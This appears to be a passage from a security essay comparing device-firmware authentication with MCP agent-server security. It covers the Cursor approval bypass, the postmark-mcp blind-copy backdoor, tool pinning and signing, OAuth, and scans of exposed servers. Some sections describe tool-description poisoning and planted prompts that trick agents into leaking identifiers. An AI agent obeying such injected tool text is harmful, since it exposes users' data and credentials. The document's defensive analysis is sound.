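The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group Distributed Management Task Force, also lets a computer check a device's firmware. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When a computer finds a new network card, for example, the two first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods. The computer then obtains the card's certificates, sends a random value, and checks the signed answer, much as with USB-C. Next it requests measurements of the card's firmware and settings, which it can compare with the values it expects.

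Comparing a card's measurements with expected values identifies its content more precisely than any rule based on a product number. But somebody has to supply those values and update them with every firmware release, and the host must trust the part of the card that produces the measurements. SPDM does not specify how makers should create and protect the private keys, and de Freitas and colleagues assume that an attacker doesn't have them.

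In one prototype, a computer's firmware checks every PCI Express and USB device before the operating system starts. If a device fails the check, the firmware doesn't use it but continues starting the computer. The checks increased the number of instructions during this stage by 13% on average and the number of processor cycles by 8%. The prototype ran in an emulator, so these figures don't show how long a real device would take to respond.

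Emulation was partly a necessity because, according to de Freitas and colleagues, AMD, Nvidia, HPE, Intel and others were still designing and producing hardware that supports SPDM as of May 2026. Data centres have the strongest reason to buy it. They can use TDISP, a PCI Express protocol that builds on SPDM, to let a protected virtual machine verify a device before giving it access to the machine's private memory. AMD's newer processors allow this. Someone who borrows a dock for a laptop will usually have to rely on the IOMMU instead. Even a verified card can have a bug in its genuine firmware.

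### Names and addresses of MCP servers

Agent hosts can find MCP servers through registries, which are catalogues much like those in app stores. The official public registry links each server name to its publisher's GitHub account or web domain, so a stranger can't publish under a company's domain without gaining control of it. The stranger can still choose a similar name and hope users don't notice.

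An organisation can give its staff a list of approved servers. If the list records only the name in the agent host's settings, it has the same weakness as a list of USB product numbers, because whoever writes the entry chooses the name. It is better to record the full launch command of a local server or the web address of a remote one.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP, points out that the protocol has "no mandatory cryptographic server identity or content integrity". Trust in a server depends on its address or its location on the user's disk. An HTTPS address is harder to fake than a USB vendor number, because the site's certificate is cryptographic proof that the server controls the domain. However, the operator can replace the program behind the address at any time.

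Popularity is a poor guide to which servers belong on an approved list. In the census of the official registry that found no overtly poisoned descriptions, Kraishan compared servers' GitHub stars with signs of weak security in their code. Among the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had at least one serious warning. The share was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-lowest tenth, and it rose and fell irregularly in between. About 44% of the warnings in a hand-checked sample were false alarms, so these percentages are more useful for comparing groups than for counting insecure servers.

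### Servers that changed under the same name

Kraishan's census also measured how much servers change after publication. The registry holds 72,606 records, one for each version of a server, and 8,900 servers had more than one version. For those servers, a program made 37,160 comparisons between each version and the next, looking for changes in the description, software packages and remote addresses.

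Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. Kraishan classed a change as silent if the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed, and found at least one silent change in 40.6% of the servers. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's name stayed the same but its remote address moved to a different host.

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every rewritten description as a silent change. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change, 3,242 in all, had rewritten their descriptions, and many of these edits were probably corrections or better advertising. Kraishan alleges no wrongdoing by the operators of the 370 servers that moved, and expects that most of the moves were routine migrations.

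The moves matter because the registry doesn't show whether a server has a new hosting company or a new, hostile owner. They affect only users whose agent host looks up the server's name again and connects to the new address. An agent host that copied the old address into its settings will keep using it. Kraishan recommends asking for the user's consent again when a server's host changes.

Among servers that changed at all, at least half did so on the day they were first published. This mainly shows that authors quickly correct new entries. Kraishan concludes that what a user reviewed at installation had typically changed by the end of that day, but this doesn't follow, because the time is measured from publication and most users install the server later.

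The census also misses changes to tool definitions, which affect a model most. None of the 72,606 records contains the server's tool definitions, because the registry has no field for them. A server could rewrite the instructions its tools give to the model, and the registry's history would not show the change. Kraishan therefore proposes that the registry store tool definitions with each version, so that agent hosts can show users what changed.

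Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious security warning. Careless development may explain both, and the census can't show whether one causes the other. An organisation could still use frequent unexplained changes as a simple way to pick servers for closer review.

### Approval that outlived the approved command

In 2025, the code editor Cursor did not check whether an MCP server's settings had changed since the user approved it. A member of a programming team could add a harmless server to the project's shared settings, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its launch command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer without asking again. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), confirmed that an attacker could do this by modifying "an already trusted MCP configuration file".

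Check Point Research reported the flaw to Cursor on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix on July 29. Cursor didn't mention the flaw in the release notes, but Check Point found in tests that any change to the settings, even an added space, now made Cursor ask for approval again. According to Tenable, nobody had exploited the flaw before it was disclosed.

Cursor's fix ties approval to the exact text of the settings, so even a cosmetic edit now causes a prompt. This is a minor inconvenience because the file rarely changes. But the settings usually only name the program, so a changed program with the same name doesn't cause a prompt.

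The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's author controlled. Although the package's name suggested that it came from Postmark, the company had not published it.

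If an agent host's launch command named the package without a version number, the host could have fetched the harmful version the next time it started the server. The command in the settings would not have changed, so even Cursor's corrected check would not have triggered a prompt. The tool's description didn't need to change either, since the tool still sent email. The author later withdrew the package from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, but this did not delete the copies users had already installed.

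### How pinning works

Pinning means recording the exact content that someone approved and refusing it if it later changes. For a local weather server, an agent host could do it as follows:

1. The user chooses one specific version of the server's package instead of "the latest".
2. The host downloads that version along with the other packages it depends on, calculates a hash of each, and saves the hashes.
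3. The host starts the server in a container and requests its list of tools. It calculates another hash from everything the model will read, including names, descriptions and parameter notes.
4. The user or a reviewer reads the definitions and approves them, and the host saves the approved text.
5. Before each later start, the host checks the packages against the saved hashes. Whenever it fetches the list of tools, it checks that too. If anything differs, the host withholds the tool, shows what changed, and waits for approval.

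Pinning an early version of postmark-mcp would have protected users, because the host would have kept running the code they had approved. Someone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the harmful code, so pinning can't replace reviewing the code first.

The second step is easy to leave incomplete. A server's own package may stay the same while a package it depends on changes. Kraishan's scan flagged 425 servers (3% of those with available code) for dependencies without a fixed or verified version. A pinned program can also download new data or instructions while it runs, so the host should still limit what the program can access.

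Pinning also delays security fixes, since a pinned program keeps its bugs until someone approves an update. A company might have a reviewer compare each new version with the old one. A single user is more likely to approve updates without reading them, but waiting several days before installing one gives others time to discover a malicious release.

The host can pin only a remote server's address and tool definitions, because the program runs on somebody else's computer. The operator of a remote mail service could add a blind copy, as postmark-mcp did. The request, the confirmation and the hash of the tool definitions would all stay the same, so the host would not detect the change.

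Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft recommends a registry that pins tool definitions and flags changes to them. Dhamsania suggests that this catches a trusted server that silently changes its behaviour, but it does so only if the change appears in the definitions. To verify a remote server's code, the host would need something like the firmware measurements in SPDM, and MCP doesn't require servers to provide such measurements. A user who can't accept unverified remote code can sometimes run a pinned local copy, if the tool doesn't depend on the operator's own service.

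### What OAuth proves

Many remote MCP servers make users log in, but the login does not check the server. MCP uses OAuth, a widely used system that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the account's password. When a user connects an agent to a remote mail server, the agent host sends them to a login page, where they log in and agree to permissions such as reading messages. The login service then issues a token, which the host's client includes in its requests to the server.

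USB Type-C Authentication has the device prove its identity to the host, whereas an OAuth token shows the mail server that the client may use an account in specific ways. The token gives the client no evidence that the server will handle messages honestly. A malicious server can complete the login correctly and then copy every message it has permission to read.

MCP launched without authorization rules. According to Dhamsania's history of the changes, the maintainers added OAuth in March 2025. Three months later they required each token to be meant for a particular server, which stops a malicious server from obtaining tokens for other services. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, a future version will tighten the July 2026 check on which login service sent a response by expecting clients to reject responses that don't name the service.

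These rules help keep credentials away from the wrong service, but they can't protect a user who chose a hostile server and gave it permission to read their mail.

### Signed tool definitions

In 2025, Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) to add the missing proof about the server's side. Under ETDI, each provider signs its tool definitions with a private key, and the agent host checks the signature before it shows the tool to the model. Each definition also has a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. If the definition changes, it needs a new version number and the user must approve it again.

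ETDI would stop an impostor without Postmark's key from publishing a tool as Postmark's. It would also reveal if someone altered a definition on its way to the host. But it can't stop a provider from signing a poisoned description, because the signature shows only who wrote the text. It also wouldn't have caught the change in postmark-mcp, because the author could have signed every version, and the blind copy was in the code, which a signature on the tool's definition doesn't cover.

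The proposal also needs someone to decide which keys belong to which providers. The USB Implementers Forum could base its certificates on vendor numbers it had assigned for years, and it still made the certificates optional. MCP has many small authors who write and publish servers quickly. If hosts refused their unsigned tools, users would lose much of what the protocol offers. If hosts accepted them, an attacker could leave the signature out. A company's internal list avoids this problem because the company can sign the definitions it has reviewed and have its agent hosts reject everything else.

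Signatures are most useful for updates. With pinning alone, a host can't tell whether a new version comes from the original author or from someone who has taken over the server's address. If the host also checks signatures, it can tell, as long as the author's key is still safe. It could then refuse a version signed with an unknown key and show the user only changes from the approved publisher. Someone still has to read those changes, because postmark-mcp's approved publisher added the blind copy.

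## Who sets the safe default

Certificates, signatures and memory checks protect only the people whose computers or agents use them. Most people keep a product's default settings, so a fix usually reaches them when someone else turns it on. For devices, that can be the standards body, the operating system's developer or the device's maker. For agents, it can be MCP's maintainers or the developers of agent hosts, servers, or the software kits used to build servers.

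### From demonstration to default

The table compares when each danger became known, when a fix existed and when users got that fix without doing anything.

| Danger | Shown | Fix available | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun offers a program on a USB stick | 2008, by the Conficker worm | 2009 | Windows 7 in 2009; XP and Vista in February 2011 |
| An external device reads all memory | 2004, over FireWire | About 2008, in the first processors with an IOMMU | macOS in 2012; Windows on new computers in 2018; Linux, for Thunderbolt, in 2019 |
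| A memory stick poses as a keyboard | 2014 | 2019, in part, with certificates for USB-C devices | Still optional |
| A project's files start MCP servers in Claude Code | 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| MCP settings change after approval in Cursor | July 16, 2025 | July 29, 2025 | July 29, 2025 |
| A tool description gives the model orders | April 2025 | 2025, in part, with designs such as CaMeL | Not part of MCP |

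After the first processors with an IOMMU appeared, Windows users waited about ten years for a version of Windows that used it to protect against external devices. Users of Claude Code and Cursor waited three weeks at most for a fix. For each agent, a single company controlled the faulty program and could fix it with an ordinary update.

The memory fix also needed new firmware from every computer maker. Intel's processors had included an IOMMU since 2013, according to Thunderspy, but computers with Windows' protection didn't appear until 2018 or 2019. Software fixes can be slow too. Microsoft had a working AutoRun update for XP and Vista in August 2009 but took another 18 months to send it out automatically.

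Tool poisoning resembles the slow cases more than the two quick repairs, because no single company can fix it for everyone and the strongest defences make agents less useful.

### Which attackers a maker plans for

A threat model is a maker's decision about which attackers its product should withstand. It matters for defaults because makers rarely issue security fixes for attacks outside it, however well researchers demonstrate them.

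The Thunderclap researchers began contacting vendors in 2016 and got very different answers. Microsoft accepted responsibility for defending against memory attacks in 2018. The FreeBSD project left malicious peripherals outside its threat model. That decision had some justification, because FreeBSD did not then support plugging Thunderbolt devices into a running computer, according to the researchers' website, *Modern computers are vulnerable to malicious peripheral devices*. An attacker therefore couldn't attack a running FreeBSD machine by plugging in a malicious dock, though a tampered network card inside a server remained a danger.

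Linux's security team accepted the attacks as within its threat model but had no general fix. Watson and his colleagues report that the team said people use Linux in too many different environments for one solution. For now, the team said, device authentication remained the main defence. A year later, Ruytenberg's Thunderspy research showed that attackers could copy Thunderbolt identities.

Even a vendor that accepts a threat can declare it solved too early. Intel's *More Information on Thunderclap* lists the Windows, Linux and macOS versions with protections and says the researchers had not demonstrated successful attacks with those protections enabled. On their website, however, the researchers warn that Thunderbolt devices could still see all network traffic on an updated Mac, and that their more complex attacks remained relevant to Windows. Microsoft had accepted the threat but had not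 yet told driver developers how to write a driver that withstands a malicious device.

MCP's threat model assumes that users trust the local servers they install. The OX Security dispute was largely about whether that assumption is fair to developers who build on the official kits. MCP's maintainers could choose safer defaults, as Microsoft did with AutoRun, without conceding OX's point.

### What USB4 and Thunderbolt 4 require

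USB4 combines USB with most of what Thunderbolt offers, including PCI Express over a cable (PCI Express tunnelling). The USB 3.0 Promoter Group published the first version, *Universal Serial Bus 4 (USB4) Specification*, in August 2019, six months after the Thunderclap presentation. Apple, Intel and Microsoft were among its seven promoters. Watson says the Thunderclap work led to changes in the USB4 specification, but he doesn't identify them in his lecture.

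The USB Implementers Forum's *USB4 Product Test Matrix* lists tests of electrical behaviour, tunnelling and compatibility with other products, but none of direct memory access (DMA) protection. The USB4 specification could still require it, since a standard can require things that its compliance programme doesn't test.

Intel's certification for Thunderbolt 4 has a much clearer requirement. AnandTech's 2020 article *Intel Thunderbolt 4 Update* quoted Intel as requiring "Intel VT-d based or an equivalent DMA protection technology", along with operating system support. VT-d is Intel's IOMMU. Outside laboratories test each product, so a computer maker that wants to sell a Thunderbolt 4 laptop has to include the protection, whatever it thinks of the threat.

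Microsoft's rules for Windows computers cover both PCI Express tunnelling, which is the dangerous feature, and part of the protection against it. The forum tests a computer for tunnelling only if the computer supports it, but Microsoft's *USB4 Systems PCIe Tunneling Support* requires tunnelling on every exposed USB4 port, because buyers expect external graphics cards and fast drives to work with any computer. Under Microsoft's *USB4 design details and general requirements*, Windows always restricts the USB4 controller's memory access, and Kernel DMA Protection covers the devices behind the controller. Computer makers may add a switch that turns tunnelling off, but Microsoft doesn't require one.

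### ChromeOS and the Linux debate

Users can do little about this on their own. Thunderclap's website says that disabling Thunderbolt is the best protection but is generally infeasible, because people need to charge their laptops and connect devices.

According to Chromium's *USB4 security*, ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system, blocks PCI Express tunnelling by default until the computer's owner or a company's administrator turns it on. Even when tunnelling is on, the IOMMU restricts each device, and ChromeOS uses the stricter Linux protections that Intel's engineers proposed after Thunderclap. ChromeOS also limits external devices to a short list of drivers that its developers have checked, so a malicious device can't pick the weakest driver in the system.

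The ChromeOS developers decided against asking users to approve each device. They cite the Thunderspy attacks, which can copy a device's identity, and the risk that users would tire of approving devices.

This strict default is practical because many docks keep working without PCI Express. A dock with the right fallback mode can still run a display and a keyboard. Users have to change the setting only for devices that need PCI Express, such as some external drives.

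In March 2022, Linux developers argued about whether users should have any say in which devices connect. Mario Limonciello of AMD proposed that Linux connect PCI Express devices automatically whenever the IOMMU was active. Mika Westerberg of Intel objected that a traveller might want to block all of these devices while charging from a public station. Limonciello suggested using the firmware settings for that. Westerberg pointed out that Chromebooks have no firmware settings menu, and Limonciello agreed to leave the decision to software outside the kernel.

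On Linux, the default a user actually gets depends on who assembled the system. According to the kernel documentation, tunnelling is off by default when Linux manages the connection itself, "to be on the safe side". But on many computers, another program then approves every device automatically if the kernel reports IOMMU protection.

### What MCP requires of a login

MCP launched without rules on authorization. It added rules for OAuth in March 2025 and for tying each token to a single server that June. But using OAuth is still optional, as *Exposed by Design* notes, so a server that lets anyone in can comply with the authorization rules. The binding rules therefore apply mainly to developers who have already decided to require a login.

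The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol contains both binding rules and recommendations. According to the protocol's post on the release candidate, it requires clients to check which login service sent a response, but only recommends that login services name themselves in every response. The rules for tool schemas forbid software from automatically fetching outside files that a schema refers to, but only recommend that it limit the complexity of the schemas it processes.

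The maintainers sometimes turn a "should" into a "must" later, as they did with the rule that servers may request input from users only during a call. This gives developers time to adapt, but users have no guaranteed protection until the rule becomes binding.

Some critics describe the rules as weaker than they are. In June 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin submitted a draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft states that the MCP specification "does not define normative security requirements", meaning binding ones, but the token rule of June 2025 is binding. His complaint is fairer as a description of what a user can count on, since an unfamiliar remote server may have no login at all.

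### A scan of live servers

Nicolás Padilla's *Exposed by Design* measured how many MCP servers use OAuth. In July 2026, Padilla collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 working MCP servers and ran security tests on 414 of them. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

Some of the 380 servers asked for an API key or a fixed password-like token instead, so the 91.8% were not all open to anyone. Only one round of scanning counted the servers that let a caller use tools without any credential, and it found 106 of 464 (23%). This isn't always a flaw, because a public weather service, for example, may not need a login.

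The sample also over-represents servers without OAuth. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it answered an opening request, and excluded servers that returned a login error, as a well-protected server would if it required a login before answering anything. The true share of servers without OAuth is therefore probably lower than 91.8%, perhaps by a lot.

The scan left out local servers and covered only a small part of those reachable over the web. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026). *Exposed by Design* cites a Censys search in May that returned about 21,000 results. Padilla worked alone and checked the reported vulnerabilities himself.

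More worryingly, servers in the confirmed group advertised 687 tools for running commands on the server's computer, with no login required. Padilla identified these largely from their names and descriptions, so some may be harmless or confined to a sandbox. But an open tool of this kind can let a stranger control the computer without first tricking a model.

Padilla blames the defaults more than the developers. MCP's designers had local servers in mind, where the operating system already controls who can start a program, and the usual starter project still creates a web server without a login. Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used databases, once had the same problem and needed repairs across thousands of installations. He recommends that the official kits turn on OAuth for every web server, so that a developer who wants an open server has to turn it off explicitly. This seems right, because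 it would protect developers who never thought about logins and would require only one extra line of configuration from the developer of a public weather server.

### The same flaw in five organisations

A login doesn't help if a permitted user can misuse the server. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports a mistake that Mohiuddin found in servers from five organisations: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

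The flaw is server-side request forgery. A tool accepts all or part of a web address and fetches it without checking where it leads. Someone who can influence the agent can then make the server contact the organisation's internal systems, which outsiders can't reach.

Google's server for connecting agents to databases didn't check where it sent requests or restrict redirects. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and fixed it with lists of allowed and blocked addresses. JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages, one of which accepted only approved sites while the other accepted any address. JPMorgan had adapted the code from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so its own developers introduced the flaw.

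Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that unrelated teams would repeat it. The five cases support his prediction. He also says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have unresolved findings. But he was looking for this flaw, so his cases can't show how common it is. Padilla's automated tests flagged it in 29 of 414 servers (7%), which is a rough estimate because those tests rely on indirect signs.

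Server-side request forgery is much older than MCP, but MCP probably makes it more common by encouraging people to write many small tools that act on whatever a model sends them. A rule in the specification wouldn't help much, since JPMorgan's developers evidently knew about the check and still missed one tool. The official kits could do more by including a function that fetches web pages safely, so that tool authors don't each have to write the check themselves.

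### Tests for the kits and a year's notice

MCP's maintainers use a conformance suite, a set of automated tests that compare a program's behaviour with the specification, to make sure new rules reach the kits. Under a policy introduced with the July version, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the suite includes a test for it. The maintainers also use the suite to grade the official kits, and they expected top-tier kits to support the new version within ten weeks of the release candidate. Kale reports that all four did so by the end of the first day.

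This works quickly for rules that software can test, such as rejecting a response from the wrong login service. It works less well for the mistakes in Stanciuc's report, which were in the tools that developers built with the kits. A server's author can also publish without passing the suite, whereas a laptop maker needs certification to use the Thunderbolt 4 name.

The maintainers now promise to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature, which warns developers to stop using it, and removing it. The first three features deprecated under this policy are roots, sampling, and logging. A host uses roots to tell a server which folders to work in, and a server uses sampling to request text from the host's model. All three features still work, and removing each one will require a separate proposal.

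A year is a long time to keep a feature that turns out to be dangerous. But if every release broke existing programs, many developers would stay on old versions and miss the new protections. The promise also doesn't apply to agent hosts, whose developers can stop offering an optional feature such as sampling at any time.

The maintainers can remove experimental features more quickly. The November 2025 version included an experimental system for long-running tasks, with a request that listed them. Without sessions, a server could not safely limit that list to the right user, so the July version dropped the request immediately. Labelling a feature experimental until its security is clear therefore avoids some of the conflict between keeping the standard stable and removing unsafe features quickly.

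### Whether the July version moved the work to developers

Meiri, who manages a research team at the security company Akamai, wrote that the July 2026 version leaves critical security boundaries "entirely up to the developers". Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argues that this version moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run.

Kale's best example is the identifier that replaced the session, such as a shopping basket number. The identifier is now in the model's context, so a malicious message could trick the agent into revealing it or using a different one.

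Anyone who learns the number can open the basket unless the server also checks that the logged-in user owns it. Kale's headline about stolen credentials therefore describes a mistake that the new design makes easier, but a server's author can prevent it with this check, which any web shop needs.

Kale also warns that in MCP Apps, an attacker could store harmful code that later runs in the page a server displays. The sandboxed frame limits the damage, but the page's developer still has to sanitize untrusted text before showing it.

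"Entirely" is too strong, though, because the same release required clients to run checks on login services and servers to reject requests whose headers and contents don't match. Meiri also credits it with removing major older problems. Earlier versions already left containers, consent and access checks to developers. The July version gave more work to server authors in particular, many of whom are individuals with no security team.

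### Defaults in agent hosts

Developers of agent hosts have the most direct control over what users get. When Anthropic stopped Claude Code from starting a project's servers before the user approved them, the protection applied to every server, including those whose authors didn't know about the problem. Cursor's fix for changed settings worked the same way.

A host's developer can also weaken a default just as quickly, as Anthropic did when it left MCP out of the text of a newer trust dialog. A user who switches hosts gets the new company's defaults. In 2011, Windows ran on so many personal computers that one Microsoft update sharply reduced AutoRun infections. No single agent host is used that widely, so a good default in one leaves many users unprotected.

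### Required protections and an open protocol

The argument for making protections mandatory in MCP is that developers often leave them out when they have the choice. Padilla's open command tools and JPMorgan's unchecked address are both cases where developers could have added the protection but didn't. Users also can't tell from a tool catalogue which developers added protections.

The case for a small protocol with few requirements is that no single set of rules suits every server. A local file tool doesn't need OAuth, and a strict login rule would burden the developer of a free public service for little benefit. Heavy requirements might also drive small developers to connect their tools outside any common standard. USB's certificates have stayed optional for similar reasons.

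A requirement also needs someone who can enforce it. Intel can demand memory protection for Thunderbolt 4 because it controls certification and has laboratories to test products. MCP's maintainers can't stop anyone from publishing a carelessly written server, so adding "must" to the specification would mostly change the behaviour of developers who were already trying to follow it.

It therefore makes more sense to keep the protocol small and put the strict defaults where a few people can set them for many others. The official kits could create servers with a login unless the author turns it off. Directories could refuse servers that offer powerful tools to anyone, or at least show whether a server has a login, as Padilla suggests. Users could still add unlisted servers by hand, but ChromeOS makes a similar compromise with PCI Express devices. They are off unless the owner turns them on, so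 people who never need them are protected without having to know what they are.
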